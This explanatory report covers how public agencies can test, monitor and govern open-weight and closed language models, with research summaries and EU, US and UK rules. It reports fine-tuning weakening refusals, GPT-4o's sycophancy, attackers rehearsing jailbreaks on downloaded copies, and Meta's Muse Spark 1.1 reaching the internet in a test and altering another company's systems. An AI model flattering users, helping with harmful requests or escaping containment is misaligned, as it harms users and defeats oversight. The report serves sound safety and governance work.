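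The agency should decide what result it needs before it sees any scores. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on the assistant may be tempted to accept any result. IMDA recommends an absolute limit on failures that could cause severe or irreversible harm. For other failures, it recommends comparing the assistant with, for example, human staff or an earlier version.

GovTech's testing service, Litmus, sets a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, which would allow 80 failures on 1,600 prompts. The prompts are deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies, so this doesn't mean one ordinary user in 20 gets an unsafe answer. Even so, a single piece of harmful specialist advice requires an investigation whatever the overall score.

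The benefits agency could require no failures on questions about appeals, evictions or threats of self-harm, and at least as many correct answers on other questions as its telephone advisers give. Even a perfect score on the first group would not rule out rare failures, because a test covers only a sample of possible questions. The agency also needs to decide when to give up. Love reports that some early DBT experiments dragged on because the teams had no clear measure of when to stop.

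After launch, the agency keeps logs so it can reconstruct what happened when something goes wrong. In NCSC-IE's example, named staff have the authority to suspend the chatbot, and they test the off switch before anyone needs it. Alerts go out when abuse or unusual answers pass a set level. Benefits queries contain private details, so the agency must also limit access to the logs and decide when to delete them.

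### Retesting after every change

The agency might fine-tune its model on past letters to give the assistant the right tone. Harmless training of this kind can weaken a model's refusals, as Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 new versions, and sent each version 288 harmful requests.

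In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The original Llama 3.1 8B helped with 0.7% of harmful requests. After light fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of general instructions or programming tasks, it helped with 34% to 59%. When the researchers adjusted all of its weights, one version helped with 84%. One version began planning a bank robbery on request, although nothing in the training examples encouraged crime.

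The type of data made a large difference. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but the mathematics problems weakened them in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random settings also produced differences of up to 26 points between versions made from the same model and data. The agency therefore has to test the exact version it will use, even if an earlier training run gave a safe result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) likewise calls for several rounds of training and testing before anyone estimates how safe a fine-tuned model is.

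Training a model for a specialist field doesn't reliably make it safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made the UltraMedical models safer but three other model families less safe.

The size of such effects depends partly on how researchers measure them. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes reply with nonsense, which automatic judges score unreliably, and that using a different benchmark or judge can change the conclusion. This is less of a problem for the results of Cao and colleagues, because they counted incoherent replies separately and their two AI judges agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a reply from the lightly fine-tuned models helped the requester.

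The results matter for a benefits assistant even though few claimants will ask it how to rob a bank. They show that training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour in other areas, where tests of the new skill wouldn't detect the change. After fine-tuning, the agency should repeat all its tests, including those that seem unrelated to the new training.

Other changes also call for retesting. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can weaken its refusals or make it refuse more often, according to research that *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews. IMDA advises repeating the original tests after a significant change to the model, its instructions or its connections to other systems. A smaller set is enough for routine reviews, and user complaints may show that the tests need new questions.

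Cao's experiment also gives a reason to want access to the weights. The researchers trained probes on the original models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. Probes that read the model's internal activity at the end of the request still worked, missing at most 3% of harmful requests. Probes that read it just before the answer missed a median of 39% in the versions with weakened refusals. An agency could therefore use a probe to catch requests that its fine-tuned model no longer refuses, but it would have to choose the right point at which to read the activity and retest the probe along with everything else.

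### How one department runs its own models

DBT began hosting its own models to keep sensitive information inside the department. Lambert (2025), a data scientist there, explains in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* that public AI tools could expose trade negotiations or personal data from businesses. Staff wanted to use language models to:

- group the articles of free trade agreements by topic
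- extract structured data from long documents
- analyse large numbers of responses to policy consultations
- measure the sentiment of parliamentary debates

Some teams were already using open models, but only on ordinary processors, which are too slow for the more powerful models. DBT now runs models on Amazon's SageMaker service, inside a private section of Amazon's cloud that belongs to the department's internal data platform. The platform is cut off from the public internet, and only authorised staff can use it. The department also wrote a software package to make the models easier to use. To save money, teams share expensive processors, and DBT is experimenting with running larger models on smaller machines.

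In a first trial with 15 users, DBT had no critical issues and received positive feedback. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a problem that affects one user in ten would have a 21% chance of affecting none of the 15. Lambert gives no figures for accuracy, so the trial is better evidence of whether staff could use the system than of whether its analyses were right. Analysts could check whether a model puts objections from small firms in the wrong category by sorting a few hundred consultation responses by hand and comparing the results with the model's.

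DBT's reasons for choosing open models were mostly about control, and Lambert doesn't mention outside research on the models' faults as a reason.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) chose a closed model for its public funding tool, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it uses through an Amazon service. *Business Growth Service AI Summariser* describes the safeguards: software removes personal information from the source pages, users choose from preset options, and analysts review a selection of the output every month. None of the responses in a random sample of 100 contained an invented link, though a sample this small can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. The tool uses only public information about funding and makes no decisions, so DBT had less reason to keep the model on its own platform.

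### Who has the staff for this?

Few public bodies have people who can run a language model securely, and fewer have anyone who can train a probe. NCSC-IE's two worked examples show how much the workload can vary. In one, a department of about 500 people buys a browser-based assistant. The department writes usage rules, trains staff, runs a four-week pilot and checks the logs every month. In the other, a large department runs a public chatbot on an open model. That department needs a dedicated engineering team and a specialist contractor. It also has to follow security notices for every component, test upgrades and have testers try to break in every year.

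The second department has more to do because it takes on jobs that a provider would otherwise handle. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* distinguishes between organisations that create a model, those that adapt it, those that host it and those that build applications with it. A closed provider may do several of these jobs. A public body that fine-tunes and hosts an open model does all of them except creating the model. The Partnership warns that when many organisations are involved, some responsibilities can end up with none of them.

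Shared government hosting lets one specialist team serve many agencies. In Singapore, GovTech runs Litmus for testing and Sentinel for filtering. It also offers a platform where agencies can use approved commercial models with Sentinel's filters built in, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. A central team could host open models in the same way, as DBT does for its own staff. A small agency would get a fixed model version and tested filters without hiring engineers. However, a blind spot in the shared filter would affect every agency that relies on it.

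Outside auditors can provide skills that an agency needs only occasionally. In a project with IMDA, the testing company Resaro examined a search assistant for Singapore Airlines, combining automatic measures of accuracy with reviews by subject experts. However, an auditor's report describes only one version of a system, so an agency that changes its model every few months needs a contract that covers retesting.

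Managed services are the easiest to run because the provider maintains the model and usually supplies some filters. In exchange, the agency can't use probes and loses most control over updates. That may be reasonable for an assistant that explains public rules, especially if the contract fixes the version long enough for the agency to test it. The case for shared government hosting is stronger when the assistant handles confidential records.

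Even well-staffed departments hire outside help. Contractors from Accenture made up less than half of the team behind the Department for Business and Trade's funding tool, and in October 2025 the department advertised for more outside partners in its *AI³ Delivery Partners Project* (2025). Public bodies can also share their methods. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) describes a testing framework that UK officials wrote together and any department can adapt.

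Under any of these arrangements, the agency still needs its own advisers, because they know which mistakes would hurt a claimant. They have to write the test questions, mark the answers and read the queries the filter flags. Love reports that DBT asks subject experts to commit their time throughout an experiment. If the benefits agency can't spare an adviser to mark a few hundred test answers, it is unlikely to find the 24 hours a month needed to read flagged queries.

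## What can be done when a flaw is found after release?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered its users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Three days later OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version, so users didn't have to wait for a finished repair. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company was still testing fixes.

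Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its files and published corrected ones, but anyone who had already downloaded the old files could have kept using and sharing them. NTIA's *Public Safety* likewise concludes that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of a model's weights.

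A council that used GPT-4o through ChatGPT would have received both the flattering version and the later fix automatically. A downloaded model changes only when the council updates or modifies it, so its flaws remain until then, but the developer can't introduce new ones remotely.

### What the developer loses and the deployer keeps

After release, a developer can't see who is running its model or for what purpose, so it can't spot a pattern of bad answers or write to the people affected. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models on the developer's own service, altered versions that people upload, and warnings from other companies. These can reveal a type of problem but not which organisations have it. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month, but Z.ai can't tell from that figure whether any went to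 a benefits agency.

The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it. If many services use the same few models, one unfixed flaw can make them all fail in the same way.

A public body can still switch off, filter, retrain or replace its own copy of the model. According to NTIA, when a deployer doesn't want the security weaknesses that a model brings into an application, they are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

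### From the first report to the retest

Suppose university researchers find that the benefits agency's model tends to agree with users who state something false with confidence. A claimant writes, "I have three months to appeal, don't I?" and the assistant says yes, although the limit is one month. The agency's response could go as follows:

1. Someone at the agency comes across the finding. The developer has no list of the people who downloaded the model, and unless a supplier's contract requires it, there may be nobody with a duty to tell the agency.
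2. Staff look up which version they are running and repeat the researchers' test on it. Fine-tuning or compression may have made the fault worse, or removed it.
3. They limit the harm at once. They could switch the assistant off, send every question about deadlines to an adviser, or show a fixed text with the correct limits. In an urgent service, switching off could do harm of its own.
4. They search the logs for claimants who have already received a wrong deadline, and contact those they can identify.
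5. They fine-tune the model on examples in which the assistant corrects a mistaken claimant, or they replace it with an earlier version, a corrected one or a different model.
6. They run the full set of tests again, since the repair may have weakened something else, and then restore the service.

UK government guidance on publishing source code, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, sets a minimum standard that would also help with open models. Each system needs a named owner, a monitored address for fault reports, a process for sorting them, and agreed deadlines for repairing serious faults. If nobody can maintain a system safely, its owners should fix that or retire the system. The guidance concerns ordinary software, which is usually easier to repair than a model.

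Most of the delay can come before the agency learns of the flaw. Suppose the flaw misleads 20 claimants a month and the agency hears of it 45 days after the researchers publish, when it has already misled about 30 people. If staff take five days to confirm the fault and then withdraw the deadline answers, the total reaches 33. If they leave the assistant running for another month while they retrain it, the total is 53. A provider that withdrew a faulty closed model within three days would have limited the total to two. But a provider may be slower than OpenAI was, or may not accept that there is a fault, and its customers can't repair the model themselves. An agency with its own copy can make the repair without the provider's agreement.

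Modified versions cause a further delay. If the developer publishes corrected weights, an agency that has fine-tuned the old ones would lose its own training by simply replacing them, so it has to repeat the fine-tuning, compress the model again if necessary, and test the result. An agency that downloaded somebody else's variant has to wait for that person to do this work, or do it itself.

Going back to an earlier version is quicker if the agency has kept one, but that version may have the same flaw. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that all the improvements came from later training. Switching from GLM-5.3 back to GLM-5.2 probably wouldn't remove a flaw that arose when Z.ai trained the base model.

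### Finding the other affected versions

Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 lists 3 fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions. The list depends on people declaring which model they started from, so it can miss a version that a company has renamed. Researchers have developed two main ways to recognise such a model.

A developer can add a fingerprint to a model before release, such as an odd reply to a secret phrase or a faint pattern spread across the weights. Anyone who knows the secret can then check a suspect model for it. Some fingerprints work only through the software that picks each word, so a user can switch them off. Fingerprints in the weights last longer, but Casper and colleagues report that even the sturdier ones are vulnerable to combinations of changes and to distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. No standard test measures how well fingerprints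 survive a realistic series of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning.

Researchers can test whether two models share an ancestor, even without a fingerprint, by checking whether their weights are too similar to be a coincidence. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models should match no better than chance. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a model's descendants still closely resemble it.

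Casper and colleagues say that comparing two models takes little computation. An agency that suspects its supplier has renamed a flawed model could therefore compare the two, provided it can get the weights of both. Mapping a whole repository is much harder because it would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. A test that wrongly linked one in 1,000 unrelated models to the flawed one would also raise about 2,000 false alarms among two million models.

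Current tests have other gaps. They are mostly designed for models with a single parent, so they don't handle models made by averaging the weights of several others. Distilled models are difficult too, because they can have a different design from the original. People can also try to disguise a model's origin. Nobody can test a version that a council keeps on its own server and never uploads.

Shared ancestry helps identify which models might have a flaw, but each one still needs its own test. Even versions made from the same model and data can behave differently, as Cao and colleagues found with refusals.

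In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that a version of a model had received a particular kind of safety training. This would help an agency check whether its variant includes the repair. But producing such a proof currently takes far too much computing power for models trained on trillions of tokens.

### When the danger lies outside the service

Others can remove the safeguards a developer builds into published weights. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it can publish a safer version, but the earlier one remains in circulation. The risk therefore lasts as long as people keep copies and find the model useful.

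A criminal who alters a copy of the model on another computer doesn't change the agency's model, its filters or its answers to claimants, or gain access to the agency's records. This holds as long as the agency lets only authorised staff change its model and settings.

Someone who wants to manipulate the benefits assistant could still download the same model, try thousands of messages in private and send only the one that works. NTIA notes that attacks discovered on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so buying a closed model reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The agency's own filters and limits on what the assistant can do are harder to practise against, because the attacker doesn't have a copy of them.

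Attackers could also use a published model that is good at hacking against the agency's other computers, whichever model runs its chatbot. The UK guidance advises departments to expect attacks sooner after a weakness is discovered, and to fix weaknesses faster. The agency would need to do this even if it used no AI.

### A framework for deciding before release

A developer can't undo a release, so it has to settle most questions about release risk beforehand. Tse and colleagues published a framework in 2026 to help with this. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote it jointly with Z.ai. Z.ai develops open-weight models, so it has helped write rules by which people may judge its own products.

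The framework asks developers to consider four dimensions together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people will use the model, including the rules and oversight that apply there.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. It may be a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability covers the abilities that make a harm possible, including those that a well-resourced team could bring out with further training.
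- Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand the harm and recover from it, for example through good computer security.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement of this and give no formula.

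Under the framework, open-weight models should reach the threshold for extra precautions at a lower level of capability than closed ones. The provider of a closed model can reduce some of the risk by screening requests, suspending accounts or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't choose who uses them or enforce conditions on their use. For example, if a closed model needs extra precautions when it scores 60 on a test of hacking, an open-weight model might need them at 45, though the framework sets no such numbers.

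The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Judgement of the risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that others may alter | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow up reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with added precautions | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

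The zones work best for a model that is still on the developer's computers. If a model moves into the red zone after release, there is nothing left to suspend, and the framework relies on websites that distribute models, hosting companies and deployers. They can remove files or cut off customers, but no single organisation is in charge. The framework therefore emphasises precautions before release, such as filtering the training data.

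Basing a release decision on societal resilience is also hard because published weights can spread to any country. A country with well-maintained computer systems might cope with a new hacking tool that would be disastrous for hospitals running old software elsewhere. A developer can't publish the weights only in the first country, so it would have to either judge by the least prepared country, which could rule out many releases, or accept that some places will suffer more harm than its judgement allows for.

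### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives a few users access first and widens access while it can still reverse its decision. Casper and colleagues recommend this so that developers can notice unexpected uses and improve safeguards before publishing the weights. The practice does not appear to have been common. They found no mention of it in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models released in 2025, although a developer may take a precaution without reporting it.

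Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, and the model card explains that its hacking skills had developed faster than expected. According to Axios, Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find security flaws, so presumably the surprise was how good it became. The weights appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

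According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users gained access through Z.ai's service, and the weights were released last. But *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. Perhaps the partners had finished their main tests by then. If not, the first two stages overlapped, and the release was less gradual than the framework suggests.

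*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections on the hosted model: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy lacks the other two, and a good result on Z.ai's service may not hold for an agency's own copy.

A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had previously said publicly that it was delaying a release for safety reasons. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so it is not impartial, but the delay was a real precaution, though a short one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Under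 the one lasting condition in Z.ai's licence, organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model as a service to others, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This affects a few very large hosts and does not stop a criminal from misusing a private copy.

Security specialists may be able to find weaknesses in how a model handles hacking requests in two weeks. They are unlikely to discover that the model agrees with claimants who have the wrong appeal deadline, because they would not be looking for that.

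### Would stricter thresholds prevent much harm?

The main objection to lower thresholds is that withholding a model prevents harm only if people who would misuse it can't get the same help elsewhere. NTIA judged the marginal risk from open weights in hacking to be uncertain. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and many hackers might see little reason to change their methods. That assessment predates models such as GLM-5.3, but the reasoning still applies. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If only the cautious company withholds its model, researchers and public bodies lose a useful model, while criminals can still download the other company's.

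Tse and colleagues accept part of this argument. They would base a developer's precautions on how its model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most thorough tests and an outside audit, one that equals them should get standard tests, and one far behind should get only light checks. They add that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

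The risk added by releasing GLM-5.3 also depends on which model it is compared with. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, seems a more useful comparison than Anthropic's closed Fable 5, because closed providers can refuse requests and suspend accounts, so a criminal can't count on getting Fable 5's full ability. Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported scores of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 for Fable 5, so the release was a large step up from Kimi K3 but added no new ability compared with Fable 5.

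The case for holding back is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level, and much weaker for the fourth. But looking at each release separately can mislead. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the danger after five steps is 61% above the starting point, though no single developer added much. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically and adjust their thresholds to it.

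## What do governments require when public bodies use open models?

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is voluntary, but governments have their own rules, some of them binding. Rules on releasing a model apply to its developer, and rules on using it apply to the public body that uses it. A developer that publishes its model's weights can be exempt from some of the release rules, but a benefits agency that chooses an open model still has to follow the rules on use.

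### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and another for AI systems, the products and services that people build with these models. Under the Act, the "provider" of a model or system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

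The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as amended in 2026, exempts providers of free and open-source models from two documentation duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds a third exemption, from the duty to appoint an EU representative, and lists the extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones.

| Duty of the model's provider | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
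|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to those who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

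A model qualifies as open source only if its provider publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, and doesn't charge for it. The licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model, so one that forbids certain uses, as BLOOM's does, may not qualify.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7 × 10^23, well below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on a similar amount of text, comes to about 3.6 × 10^25, above the threshold. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for this amount of training, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

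Under these rules, the developer of a very large open model must explain its abilities, limits and training data to a public body that uses it to build a service. Developers of small open models are exempt, which is odd because a public body is more likely to be able to run a small model. The Commission justifies the exemption by the transparency that open models already provide. This is optimistic, since Wan and colleagues found that most open-weight companies disclose little beyond the weights.

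The training-data summary should fill part of this gap, but readers can't use it to check whether the training data contains a particular benchmark question or patient's name. The summary must follow an official template, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

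The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban to the Act that does take account of how a provider releases its system. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to make such material and those whose providers lack reasonable safeguards against it. The regulation's preamble says that corrective measures should be reasonable in view of the release strategy, and mentions open-source releases, which a provider can't recall.

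### What the EU asks of public bodies

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts free open-source systems unless somebody puts them into service for a high-risk use or the Act's bans or transparency rules cover them. The Digital Omnibus left this provision unchanged.

Some duties already apply at every level of risk. Public bodies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and include duties to inform users and mark AI-generated content. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. An agency that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and runs it under its own name is the chatbot's provider, so it must make sure claimants know they are dealing with a machine.

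The Digital Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. In exceptional cases, deployers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct discrimination. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep other parties from accessing the records, and delete them afterwards. A housing department may find it easier to keep other parties out if it runs the model on its own servers, though this advantage comes from controlling the model rather than inspecting it.

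The heavier duties cover high-risk systems. Annex III, one of the Act's lists, defines these by use, regardless of whether the model is open, and includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The list probably doesn't cover the benefits agency's website assistant, which only explains rules, but it does cover a model that scores claims for a decision.

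The council's letter summariser is harder to classify. A system on the list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. Its provider must record the reasons and register the system. To use this exemption, a council that built its own summariser would have to argue that leaving out a tenant's asthma couldn't significantly affect their case.

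The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

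Once the duties apply, a public body that deploys a high-risk system must do the following under the European Commission's *Article 26*:

- follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to carry it out
- check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and report the problem if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or rights
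- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- register its use in an EU database, and not use a system that the provider has failed to register
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

Before first using the system, the public body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the body to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, and what harm they might suffer. The body must plan for human oversight, and for complaints and other remedies if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI on the market.

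Choosing an open model can add to this work. An agency that buys a finished system receives instructions and technical documentation from the supplier. An agency that builds its own high-risk system on a downloaded model is both provider and deployer, so it has to write the instructions, manage the risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the model's developer was exempt from documenting it, the agency may have to test the model to find out what a supplier would otherwise have told it.

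Fine-tuning is unlikely to make the agency responsible for the model itself. The European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, set the threshold for this at a third of the computing power used in the original training. To reach it with a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the agency would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion more.

Systems already in service when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launches a claims-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before it has to comply. A significant design change would end the exemption early, which could discourage the agency from replacing a flawed model with a better one.

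### A US review that leaves open models out

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a process for reviewing the most advanced AI models before release. Developers can give the government and selected partners access for up to 30 days. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) notes that the order rules out using the process as a mandatory licence. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in the article, doubts that a company could refuse in practice if the White House considered its model a security risk.

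Officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It also states that it does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering adding open-weight models later.

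As of September, the White House had still not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so even the scope of the exclusion is uncertain. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for American open-weight models, while Axios reports one for open models generally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview.

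Shortly before, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies had signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which opposed early restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights increase competition, let outsiders find and repair weaknesses, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They admitted that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, but rejected prohibition as the answer.

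MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models would be a mistake but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this business decision does not reduce the danger that the new model will behave the same way.

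Because a developer can't recall published weights, 30 days of testing before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, but a review can also measure what the model can do without them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their answers. This is only partly convincing, because a closed provider can reject the training data or close the account.

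Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials, but a voluntary American process could hardly compel their developers to take part. MacCarthy proposes that the government ban models that fail and require hosts such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies to enforce the ban. This would stop a town hall from using such a model but would be less effective against a criminal who already had a copy.

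Nolan also reports that some open developers worry that customers will see the reviewed closed models as government-approved. A public body should not treat the review as approval for its own service. The review concerns national security, its results are not public, and nothing reported suggests that reviewers check whether a model gives, for example, the correct appeal deadline.

### Rules for US federal agencies

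The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum classifies a use of AI as high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. As in the EU, the classification depends on the use, not on whether the model is open.

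OMB gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for such uses. They had to test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum also required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

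A July 2025 executive order required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, OMB told agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Under the order, officials should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. These rules work mainly through contracts, so an agency that downloads a free model has no vendor to ask and would have to look for the same information in what the developer has published.

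### The UK's playbook and public records

The UK Government (2025) sets out ten principles for public bodies in its AI Playbook, without favouring open or closed models in any of them. Under these principles, staff should choose the most suitable model for the task and accept that an older technology will sometimes work better. They should also consider their own skills, since training a model takes different expertise from using a finished one through a provider's service.

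People must check high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. The Playbook accepts that nobody can review a chatbot's replies before they go out, so it asks for human control at other stages: full testing before launch, regular checks afterwards, and a way for users to report a problem and get a human review. Chatbots should label their replies as automated.

The UK also has a public record of how government uses algorithms, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a minister says a record contains how the tool fits into decision-making, its human oversight, its technical specifications and an assessment of its risks. Suppliers must provide enough information for the record, with exemptions for commercially sensitive details. The Playbook suggests writing this requirement into contracts.

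The minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that departments had published "over 36" records by 28 November 2025. He said the standard had been compulsory for all departments and arm's-length bodies since February 2024, though according to the Playbook, it does not yet cover every arm's-length body. Councils don't have to use it, so the council with the housing letters could choose whether to publish a record. A few dozen records is a small number for all of central government, but nobody can say how many are missing without a count of the tools in use.

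In its record for its funding summariser, the Department for Business and Trade discloses which model the tool uses, what users can enter, what the software removes and how often analysts check the results. A public body can disclose this much about a closed model such as Anthropic's without the developer publishing any weights.

### What each rule makes visible

| Rule | What becomes visible | To whom | What changes if the model is open |
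|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on model providers | The model: its training data in summary, plus technical documentation | The public sees the summary; regulators and builders see the rest | Developers below the systemic-risk line need not supply the technical documentation |
| EU register of high-risk systems | The system: who uses it and for what | The public, with some exceptions | Nothing |
| EU right to an explanation | The decision: what part the AI played | The person affected | Nothing |
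| US review before release | The model: its abilities that bear on national security | The government and selected partners | The review leaves it out |
| US agency inventories | The system: what the agency uses AI for | The public, with some exceptions | Nothing |
| UK Recording Standard | The system: its purpose, oversight, technical details and risks | The public | Nothing |

Entries in the EU and British public registers will differ in how much detail they give. The European Commission's *Deployments*, in a trial version of the EU register, lists each system's name, deployer, area of use and status. A claimant could learn from such a list that an agency scores claims with AI, but would need something closer to a British record to learn how officers use the scores.

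Only the right to an explanation concerns an individual decision. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The Digital Omnibus did not postpone this article, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a claimant would probably have trouble relying on it before then.

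### What a claimant can learn from published weights

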